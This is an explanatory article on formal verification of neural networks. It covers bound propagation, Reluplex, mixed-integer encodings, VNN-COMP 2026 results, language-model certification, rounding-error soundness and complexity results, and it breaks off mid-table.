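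A verifier should also use the condition that defines each case. When z1 and z2 are both at least 0, y and z1 + z2 both equal 2 × x1. The sum of two numbers that are at least 0 can't be negative, so y is at least 0 in this case. The range of x1 alone would show only that y is at least −2. An extension of CROWN called β-CROWN automates this reasoning. It subtracts an adjustable multiple of z1 + z2 from y, which can only lower the value, and looks for the multiple that gives the highest lower bound. Here the best multiple is 1, since 2 × x1 − (z1 + z2) is 0 for every input.

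### Cutting planes

A verifier that finds the right inequalities can complete the proof for the small network without splitting. At the input (1, 1), z2 is 0, so h2 is 0, but the line 0.5z + 1 allows h2 to be as large as 1. According to *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), this happens because the relaxation considers only a neuron's summed input and ignores the individual inputs that produced it. The relaxation is weakest near the edge of the input range.

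Considering the inputs individually gives a tighter bound on y. Since x1 is at most 1, z1 is at most x2 + 1. Because x2 + 1 is never negative, h1 is also at most x2 + 1. By the same argument, h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2.

Such inequalities are called cutting planes because they cut away combinations of values that the relaxation allows but no input produces. A neuron with many inputs has an enormous number of candidate inequalities, and most of them don't help prove a given property. Choosing among them takes the verifier time, and splitting is sometimes faster.

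The leading verifiers combine all these methods. α,β-CROWN won the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It runs CROWN's backward calculation on graphics processors and optimises the slopes. If that doesn't settle the question, it splits neurons and adds cutting planes. For smaller networks, it can also use a general-purpose solver, as the earliest work on exact proofs did.

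### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Before 2017, exact verification tools could handle only very small networks, with perhaps a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised the limit to networks with 300 ReLU neurons. The first of these came from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The equations z1 = x1 + x2 and y = h1 + h2 are linear, but h1 = ReLU(z1) is not. Reluplex treats z1 and h1 as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate h1 = ReLU(z1). It corrects these violations as it searches for values that break the property.

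Suppose the property were that y stays below 1.5, which is false. Reluplex looks for an input with y of at least 1.5. A slightly simplified run starts with every variable at 0:

1. The value of y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 1.5. To keep y = h1 + h2 true, it raises h1 to 1.5 as well.
2. Now h1 is 1.5 while z1 is 0, which ReLU does not allow. Reluplex raises z1 to 1.5 and sets x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.5, so that z1 = x1 + x2 holds.
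3. These inputs make z2 equal to 0.5, but h2 is still 0. Reluplex raises h2 to 0.5, and y rises to 2.

All the conditions now hold, and (1, 0.5) is a counterexample with y = 2. Reluplex found it without splitting a neuron. The property that y is at most 2.5 is true, so no counterexample exists and the repairs can never succeed. Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and splits that neuron into its active and inactive cases when the count reaches five.

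A general-purpose solver tends to split much earlier. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that such solvers treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases and may have to work through every combination. Delaying the choice often helps, though the worst case remains. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often settled all the others. Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved only three of them within four hours, and none of the four general logic solvers tested solved more than two.

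Mixed-integer programming, the technique Gurobi uses, deals with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch s, which is either 0 or 1. For a neuron with input between −2 and 2, the solver receives four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ 2s
- h ≤ z + 2(1 − s)

If s is 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0. If s is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. Together, the inequalities describe ReLU exactly. For other bounds l and u, u replaces the 2 in the third inequality and −l replaces the 2 in the fourth.

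The solver first lets s take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the last two inequalities eliminates s and gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ 0.5z + 1. This is the same upper line as before, so the solver also starts with a bound of 3 on the small network and then has to branch on the switches.

The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* notes that this encoding is compact but that its strength depends heavily on the constants. If an engineer didn't know the true range of z and used −10 to 10, the encoding would still be exact once every switch was 0 or 1. But the opening bound on y would be 11 instead of 3, and in a larger network the solver would have to branch far more often.

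Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier. Their verifier computes rough bounds first, then better ones only for neurons whose sign is still in doubt. It averaged 3.5 seconds per picture, but about 4,600 seconds when they replaced the separate bounds l and u with a single symmetric range. They also found the full verifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a classifier mistake a digit. They took Reluplex's times from another team's experiments, so the comparison is rough, but different computers are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Mixed-integer programming had done badly against Reluplex on the aircraft networks but did well here, with much better bounds and on a different task. The quality of the bounds probably matters more than the choice of search method.

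### Proved, violated or unknown

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds. Interval arithmetic is sound because the true value of y always lies inside the computed range, but it is incomplete because it cannot determine whether y is at most 2.5. Branch and bound on the same network is both sound and complete, since it can split until every neuron has a known sign and the bounds are exact.

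An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose. With a computed range of 0 to 4, interval arithmetic returns "unknown" for both the true claim that y is at most 2.5 and the false claim that y is at most 1.5. This result doesn't show an engineer whether the network is safe. A bound that exceeds the limit isn't a counterexample, since the network's actual output may be lower. The linear bound reaches 3 wherever x1 is 1, but the network outputs only 2 there.

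In practice, incomplete methods can guarantee much less robustness than a network has. Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distance to the nearest misclassified picture with the distance that incomplete methods could guarantee. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance. A network that is robust to changes of 0.1 might therefore get a certificate only up to 0.05. The networks in this comparison were small, and their developers had not trained them to make such proofs easy.

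Complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they reach the time limit that every user sets. A longer limit can help because branch and bound can keep splitting the problem, whereas rerunning interval arithmetic on the same problem gives the same range.

A program that implements a sound method may not be sound itself, for instance because it rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation of Reluplex, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed, does not guarantee soundness.

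### Searching for a counterexample to local robustness

Most verifiers check a property by searching for a counterexample. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), which describes a common interface to 13 verifiers, splits each property into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. The verifier looks for an input that meets the precondition but whose output fails the postcondition. It reports "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds one and "unsat" if it proves that none exists. "Unsat" therefore means that the property holds, which can confuse people reading a verifier's output for the first time.

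A classifier usually computes one score per class and picks the highest. A counterexample to local robustness is therefore a picture within the stated distance of the original for which some other class scores at least as high as the original class. With ten digits, the verifier has to rule this out for nine other classes, either in nine separate searches or in one combined search.

For each rival class, the verifier should bound the difference between the two scores rather than each score separately. In the complete example network in Singh and colleagues' paper, the computed bounds put the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which class wins. But the two scores share part of their calculation, which cancels when the verifier subtracts the second from the first. The difference is between 1 and 4, so the first class always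 wins.

The first section showed that the small network's alarm at the input (0.8, 0) is robust at distance 0.2 but not at 0.4. A verifier can settle both queries without splitting because both hidden neurons are stable. At distance 0.3, the lowest y is exactly 1, which still counts as an alarm. This is the largest distance at which the property holds.

CROWN uses the same kind of search to find the largest distance it can certify for a picture, increasing the distance after each success and reducing it after each failure. Because its bounds are incomplete, the result may be smaller than the true distance, but it is never larger if the arithmetic is exact. Zhang and colleagues report certified distances up to 26 per cent larger than those from an earlier method that gave each neuron's upper and lower lines the same slope.

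Counterexamples are much easier to check than proofs. Anyone can run the network on the reported input and look at the output, and the DNNV framework does so automatically. An "unsat" answer, which means that no counterexample exists, may rest on thousands of cases, each with its own bounds, and a reader has to trust the program that worked through them.

### What a finished proof asserts

The proof about the small network shows that, with these six weights and zero biases, y is at most 2.5 whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If any part of that statement changes, the engineer needs a new proof.

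Raising the weight between h2 and y from 1 to 2, for instance, makes the output 4 at the input (1, −1), which violates the property. Rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip changes them just as retraining does, so a carmaker has to verify the version of a detector that runs in the car. The proof is also limited to its input set, where x1 is at most 1. If a faulty sensor reports x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0, the original network outputs 3, which doesn't contradict the proof.

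The property also limits what the proof can contribute to a safety argument. An upper limit on y does not show that the alarm goes off when it should. For a pedestrian detector, a robustness proof covers one photograph and the pictures within a stated distance of it. If a carmaker proves the property for 1,000 photographs, the next photograph the camera takes of a pedestrian will almost certainly not be covered by any of the proofs.

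## What has been proved, and how far the proofs can be trusted

The annual competition that α,β-CROWN won in 2026 is the best current measure of what verifiers can do. The organisers, Ladner and colleagues, ran 13 tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits usually total at most six hours, so the 186 ACAS Xu instances have a limit of 116 seconds each.

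A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and none for returning "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. The table gives the results for the top five tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth.

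| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. More than a third of its answers were counterexamples.

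Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the program from instructions in ordinary language. It combines most of the methods in the previous section and finished less than 3 per cent behind a tool that several universities have developed for years.

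SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool. It first looks for a counterexample by gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the input to move the output closer to violating the property. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN. It solved 1,551 of the competition's instances, or 46 per cent, without branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases.

The share of instances solved also depends on which instances were chosen. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373, and the two leading tools solved all 1,080. In other benchmarks the proposers removed properties that simple methods could prove, and one proposer deliberately included some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and every team could tune its tool to each benchmark. The 94 per cent figure therefore doesn't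 mean that an engineer could expect answers to 94 per cent of her questions about a new network.

The scores don't show how much verifiers improved in a year, because a tool's score depends on both the benchmarks and its rivals. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in the main track and seven tools in the final ranking. α,β-CROWN won in both years, while NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code.

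ACAS Xu allows a longer comparison because its networks and properties have not changed since 2017. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. Computers have also become faster, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

### Large networks and small regions

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on six benchmarks.

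| Benchmark | Parameters | What may vary | Instances | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | Five measurements of the aircraft's state | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 numbers that represent a sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ViT, image classification | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by 1/255 of the brightness scale | 200 | 123 | 0 |
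| MetaRoom, indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera position or angle | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by 1 to 15 units | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16, image classification | 138 million | From one to all 150,528 input values | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The winner proved every property of the largest network in the table but only 61.5 per cent of the properties of the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies computed values together and applies softmax, and both operations are harder to bound than ReLU.

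The number of inputs that vary also affects what can be proved. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Several tools solved all 32 of its instances, which cover the whole range from −2 to 2 for both inputs. Proofs for images, which have thousands of inputs, cover much smaller regions.

A ViT picture has 3,072 brightness values, which a computer usually stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The property lets each value move up or down by one step. A proof therefore covers up to 3^3,072 stored pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, but a person could hardly tell any of them from the original. The proof does not cover the same scene at dusk, when most pixels would differ by far more than one step.

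The camera movements in MetaRoom are more realistic but even smaller. Its proposers give a movement of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees as examples. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 0.01 millimetres in ten millionths of a second. The car in the first section travels half a metre between pictures, 50,000 times as far.

On the traffic-sign benchmark, which allows larger changes to the image, no tool proved any of the 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and could not decide the other nine. These networks store most of their weights as either +1 or −1 to save energy, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks. The 36 counterexamples are still useful to a maker of driving systems, because each is a slightly altered picture of a road sign that the network gets wrong.

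The proofs in the safeNLP benchmark cover only part of the system. The benchmark is meant to check, for example, that a chatbot recognises when a user asks whether it is human. A large language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts them into two classes. To define the input region, the proposers varied a sentence with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing, then drew the smallest box containing all the resulting numbers. A verifier checks the classifier on that box but not the language model, and a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box.

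### Networks changed to suit the tools

Some of the verified networks are simplified versions of the ones people use. YOLO networks find objects in pictures, as the pedestrian detector does. For the competition, the α,β-CROWN team took YOLOv2 and replaced its backbone, the large part that extracts features from the picture, with a much smaller network. The modified detector takes pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels.

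The property in the YOLO benchmark is also modest. It holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the picture, even if the change makes the detector report people who aren't there. α,β-CROWN proved this property for 66 of 72 instances.

The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the same team replaced their layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer by their own mean and spread, which change with every input. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed numbers, so it becomes a linear step that a verifier can handle without losing precision. The simplified transformers classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly.

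Another benchmark concerns networks that predict where a database has stored a record. In the original design, one network selects which of several others should make the prediction for each request. The verification tools could not easily handle this selection step, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to replace them all.

These changes are reasonable in a competition designed for many tools to attempt the same problems, but they limit what the results show about products. A carmaker that shrank its detector for verification would have to use the smaller version in the car or find a separate argument for the original.

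### Language models

Language models are much harder to verify than image classifiers. Their inputs and outputs are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs may have to try them all. The paper argues that verification needs a set of inputs with a structure the verifier can use, such as all sentences that follow a given grammar.

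Another approach varies the numbers that represent the tokens, much as an image verifier varies pixels. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The aim is to prove that no small change to the numbers representing the tokens alters the model's choice of next token. For changes of up to 0.002, the method proved this for 20 of 50 text samples.

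That certificate is weaker than the proofs in the previous section. The method relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of the samples, but tests showed that some of the certificates were false. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed all the known errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. A multiplier that passes 450 checks may still fail on the next one, so the result is closer to a well-tested estimate than to a proof. Even a true certificate would show only that the next token doesn't change, not that the token is correct or that the sentence is harmless.

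*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the output of only a single attention head, in one chosen direction. The head is one of 144 units in this version of GPT-2 that determine which earlier tokens matter. The paper observes that nobody has established how quickly the error of the usual transformer verifiers shrinks as the input region gets smaller. An engineer therefore can't predict how much smaller the region must be for a failed proof to succeed. The competition report also lists ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal from the NeuralSAT team for verifying large GPT models.

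Computer memory limits all this work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard bound-propagation programs must keep all their matrices on one graphics processor. Suppose a verifier bounds each of 100,000 neurons by a weighted sum of 100,000 earlier ones. That takes ten billion coefficients, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the graphics processor that most competitors chose has 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the matrices over several processors, using techniques invented for training large models. This removes the single-processor limit, but the bounds still loosen with every layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

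### Wrong answers

The organisers usually don't know whether a property is true. When two tools disagree, they run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. A false proof therefore goes undetected unless another tool finds a counterexample.

The 2026 results list 1,135 incorrect results from eight tools. The published totals don't separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples, which are less dangerous because they are easy to detect. A new tool, Agate, accounts for 955, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10.

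Two of the errors were probably false proofs. SobolBox runs the network on many sampled inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer says these proofs are unsound. On a benchmark with 21 instances, the leading tools found 12 counterexamples and SobolBox found 10. SobolBox reported a proof or a counterexample for all 21 and received two penalties, which is consistent with it missing two violations and reporting those properties as proved.

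The transformer benchmark shows that a claimed proof can be weak evidence even when no tool contradicts it. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, as would any program that answered "proved" every time without analysing the network. The benchmark's proposers had already removed nearly all the images for which a gradient search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

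ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct. Its developers built in a check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the computed bounds. The result still affected the ranking, because ACT's 200 proofs set the standard for full marks. α,β-CROWN finished 56 points short of a perfect total and lost more than 38 of those points on this benchmark.

### Problems with known answers

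Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One is SoundnessBench, in which the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples to some properties where a gradient search is unlikely to find them. A verifier with a soundness bug will tend to declare these false properties proved. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but received its only penalty of the competition on this benchmark. Vibecheck found 39 and made no mistakes, so it won the benchmark. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

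The answers in SAT ReLU come from logical formulas. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 formulas in which each clause joins three conditions with "or". Exactly half of them have some assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause. He then turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer.

One construction lets each input run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "a or b or c", the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 if any is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the second output sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The verifier has to find an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, or prove that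 none exists. Such an input exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright all got 100 out of 100. SuperSimple received its 14 penalties here, although it uses methods that are sound on paper and borrows its bound calculations from the α,β-CROWN team's library. These tests make Vibecheck's clean record more convincing than it would be on ordinary benchmarks alone. They can't rule out a bug that appears only with another kind of layer, such as attention.

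### Exact mathematics and rounded arithmetic

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves properties of an idealised network with exact arithmetic. A network deployed in a car uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that these are two different networks and that current verifiers prove properties of the idealised one rather than the deployed one.

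The order of the calculations affects the result, as does the precision. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. Evaluated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore gives 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, and the order of addition can vary between runs.

An attacker can exploit this by changing the small network's output from y to y − 3(1 − d), where d is the result of the first sum. In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the output stays the same, and the proof that the alarm at (0.8, 0) is robust at distance 0.2 still holds. In single precision d is 0, which lowers every output by 3. Since y is never more than 2, the output never reaches the threshold of 1, and the alarm never goes off.

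Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve the problem. Many verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the range contains the exact result. But if such a verifier calculates 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right, it gets exactly 1 and misses the 0 that the car's computer gets by calculating in a different order. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour of this kind that caused errors in every verifier they tested. To be safe, a verifier would have to cover every order of calculation that the hardware might use, which they show is much harder.

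An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a trap. Its rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when a proof has no margin. The proof for the small network's alarm has a margin at distance 0.2 but none at 0.3, where the slightest rounding error could switch the alarm off. A carmaker that trains its own detector can therefore ask for proofs with a margin, but one that buys its detector also has to consider a deliberate trap. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

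Rounding also complicates the competition's check on counterexamples. Until 2026 the organisers accepted inputs and outputs that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. For example, the small network's y never exceeds 2 when the inputs stay within their limits, which include x1 being at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1.00005, 0) would still have counted as a counterexample because it gives y = 2.0001. If one tool proved the property and another refuted it, the organisers would have had to accept both answers.

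Under the new rule, the input must meet the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that this software rounds too, so the verdict on a very close case depends on which program they chose.

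### Proofs that another program can check

Users can avoid having to trust a verifier by having it output a proof that a separate program can check. For the claim that the small network's y is at most 2.5, the proof could list the three cases from the previous section's branch and bound, with the bound for each.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each is right. It can ignore how the verifier chose the cases or found the bounds. The checker is therefore much simpler than a verifier, so people can examine it more thoroughly. If a bug in the verifier produces a false proof, the checker rejects it, whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

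Producing and checking a checkable proof takes more work as the number of cases grows, because the verifier has to record each case with its bounds and the checker has to repeat the arithmetic. That arithmetic takes longer with exact fractions than with the rounded numbers that make graphics processors fast. The 2026 competition did not require checkable proofs, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. For now, users have to take most of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs and Vibecheck's 1,947 on trust.

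A checker that uses exact arithmetic would also accept the robustness proof for the network with the hidden trap, because d is 1 in exact arithmetic. To catch the trap, the engineers would have to check the proof against the arithmetic of the car's computer, or at least run the network there and notice that the alarm never sounds.

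## How architecture changes what can be proved

The competition results showed that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The shape of the layers, the activation functions and the training method also matter, and developers can choose all of these.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time.

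Searching a ReLU network for a counterexample belongs to this class. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes the evidence as a list of which neurons are active and which are inactive at the counterexample. If both hidden neurons of the small network are active, for example, the output is 2 × x1, and a linear solver quickly finds an input with y of at least 1.5. Finding the right list is the hard part, because n neurons allow up to 2^n lists.

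Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the search is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The SAT ReLU benchmark illustrates this by turning logical formulas into networks, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all formulas. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

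A counterexample is short evidence that a property fails, but nobody knows how to give equally short evidence for every property that holds, so checkable proofs can become very long.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the activation function and the distance measure. Wurm shows that a network without activation functions can be verified in polynomial time, but such a network computes only a linear function. With ReLU, the NP evidence described above still works if distance means the largest change to any input or the sum of the changes. With ordinary straight-line distance, the input region is curved, and the problem may be much harder. If neurons use functions similar to the exponential, nobody knows whether a program could always settle the question.

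### How narrow a hard network can be

The usual constructions need many neurons in the same layer, one for each variable in the formula, so a network with only a few neurons per layer might be easy to verify, however many layers it had. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how narrow a network has to be for this to hold, using networks with a single input between 0 and 1.

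Verification takes polynomial time when a network has one neuron per layer (width 1). The output of such a network can only rise or only fall as its input increases, and each layer adds at most one bend. With twenty layers, the output has at most 21 straight pieces, and a verifier can check them all.

A layer of two neurons can compute 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying the formula again to the result gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of peaks. After 20 layers, the network has only 40 neurons but more than a million straight pieces. Checking every piece is impractical, although a cleverer method may exist.

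At width 4 the problem is NP-complete. The proof encodes a true/false assignment in the single input as the base-4 digits of a number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "a is true, b is false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16, or 0.4375. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network needs the gap between numbers whose first digit is 1 and those whose first digit is 3 to switch between true and false. Successive layers use three neurons each to read the digits and check the formula's clauses. The fourth neuron records whether the input was a valid code, since a verifier may try any number between 0 and 1.

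For smooth activation functions, exact verification runs into unsolved problems in mathematics. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, therefore allow a tolerance. The verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report none if every output stays more than 2δ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. Even this easier problem is NP-complete at width 6 for the sigmoid, tanh, GELU and other common functions.

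The same paper covers a width-4 ReLU network that receives its own output as its next input. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

| Network | Difficulty of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| No activation functions | Polynomial time |
| ReLU, width 1, any number of layers | Polynomial time |
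| ReLU, width 2 or 3, any number of layers | Unknown for arbitrary inputs; NP-complete at width 3 if only valid codes count |
| ReLU, width 4, any number of layers | NP-complete |
| ReLU, one hidden layer of any width | NP-complete |
| Smooth activation, width 6, with a tolerance | NP-complete |
| ReLU, width 4, repeated without limit | Undecidable |

Limiting only the width or only the depth therefore doesn't make verification tractable. Limiting both does, because it limits the number of neurons and so the number of cases. But the limit has to be very low, since five layers of four neurons already allow about a million cases.

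### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It implies that every complete verifier will probably fail to finish in a reasonable time on some networks. Even estimating a width-4 network's lowest output to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard, according to the 2026 work on narrow networks. A fast method such as CROWN gives valid bounds on every network, but it can't guarantee that they are always close to the true values unless NP problems are tractable.

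The theory does not show that trained networks are hard to verify. The proofs use weights that carry out logical operations digit by digit, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Duong and colleagues point out that solvers for logical formulas routinely handle very large problems despite the same worst-case difficulty. Katz and colleagues found that many neurons in the aircraft networks never needed splitting. A timeout on a pedestrian detector therefore reflects that particular detector and verifier, and a different design or a better tool might avoid it.

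*Iterated Narrow Networks* concludes that engineers who want tractable problems should restrict a network's parameters or dynamics instead of its width. Experiments are needed to find out which restrictions help.

### Comparing depth, width and inputs

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include several of the Reluplex team, reports an early observation that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for their solver than networks with a few wide ones. This does not contradict the result for width 4, since easy networks can be common even where hard ones exist. But the paper gives no figures, and the observation concerns one type of solver that later tools have outperformed.

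The benchmark generator GDVB makes more systematic comparisons possible. It takes one network as a seed and produces variants with different numbers of layers, neurons per layer and other architectural settings. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares verifiers on 60 problems built with GDVB. The seed was an image classifier with three convolutional layers, which slide filters across a picture, and one fully connected layer. The problems combine 42 variants of this network with 39 robustness properties, which differ in the picture and the permitted distance from it.

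A researcher can use such a set to test whether a tool handles extra depth or extra width better. The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled, because a network with more layers needs new weights and so computes a different function. If it takes longer to verify, the cause may be the extra layers, or the new weights may have made the network less robust.

The choice of layers can also prevent a tool from running. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that steers a small robot along a track of Lego road plates. The network takes a camera picture and outputs the coordinates of the track's centre. Many verifiers don't support its max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, or its final tanh layer. Two tools rejected the network without attempting a proof. α,β-CROWN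 would have needed changes because the network outputs coordinates instead of a class.

Bukhari and colleagues had already simplified the problem by reducing each picture from 224 by 224 pixels in colour to 112 by 112 in grey, which cut the number of inputs from 150,528 to 12,544. For changes of up to 0.001 in each normalised input, the verifier NNV could show only that the horizontal coordinate lay between 9 and 107 and the vertical one between 19 and 97. For changes of up to 0.01, its bounds covered the whole picture. The robot's makers could not use bounds this wide. The researchers took them as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but they may also mean that the verifier's calculation was too loose.

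Smaller pictures can also reduce accuracy. The three traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition process pictures 64, 48 and 30 pixels wide, and they recognise 96, 95 and 82 per cent of German signs respectively. They also differ in architecture, so picture size may account for only part of the drop.

### What undecided cases hide

The clearest recent comparison of network widths comes from a benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, described by Ladner and colleagues. He trained pairs of image classifiers to be provably robust, each pair made up of a convolutional network called CNN-7 and a wider version of it. He used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

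For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved local robustness. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the range that must contain the true share of robust pictures. Its upper end counts every undecided picture as robust.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible robust share |
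|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
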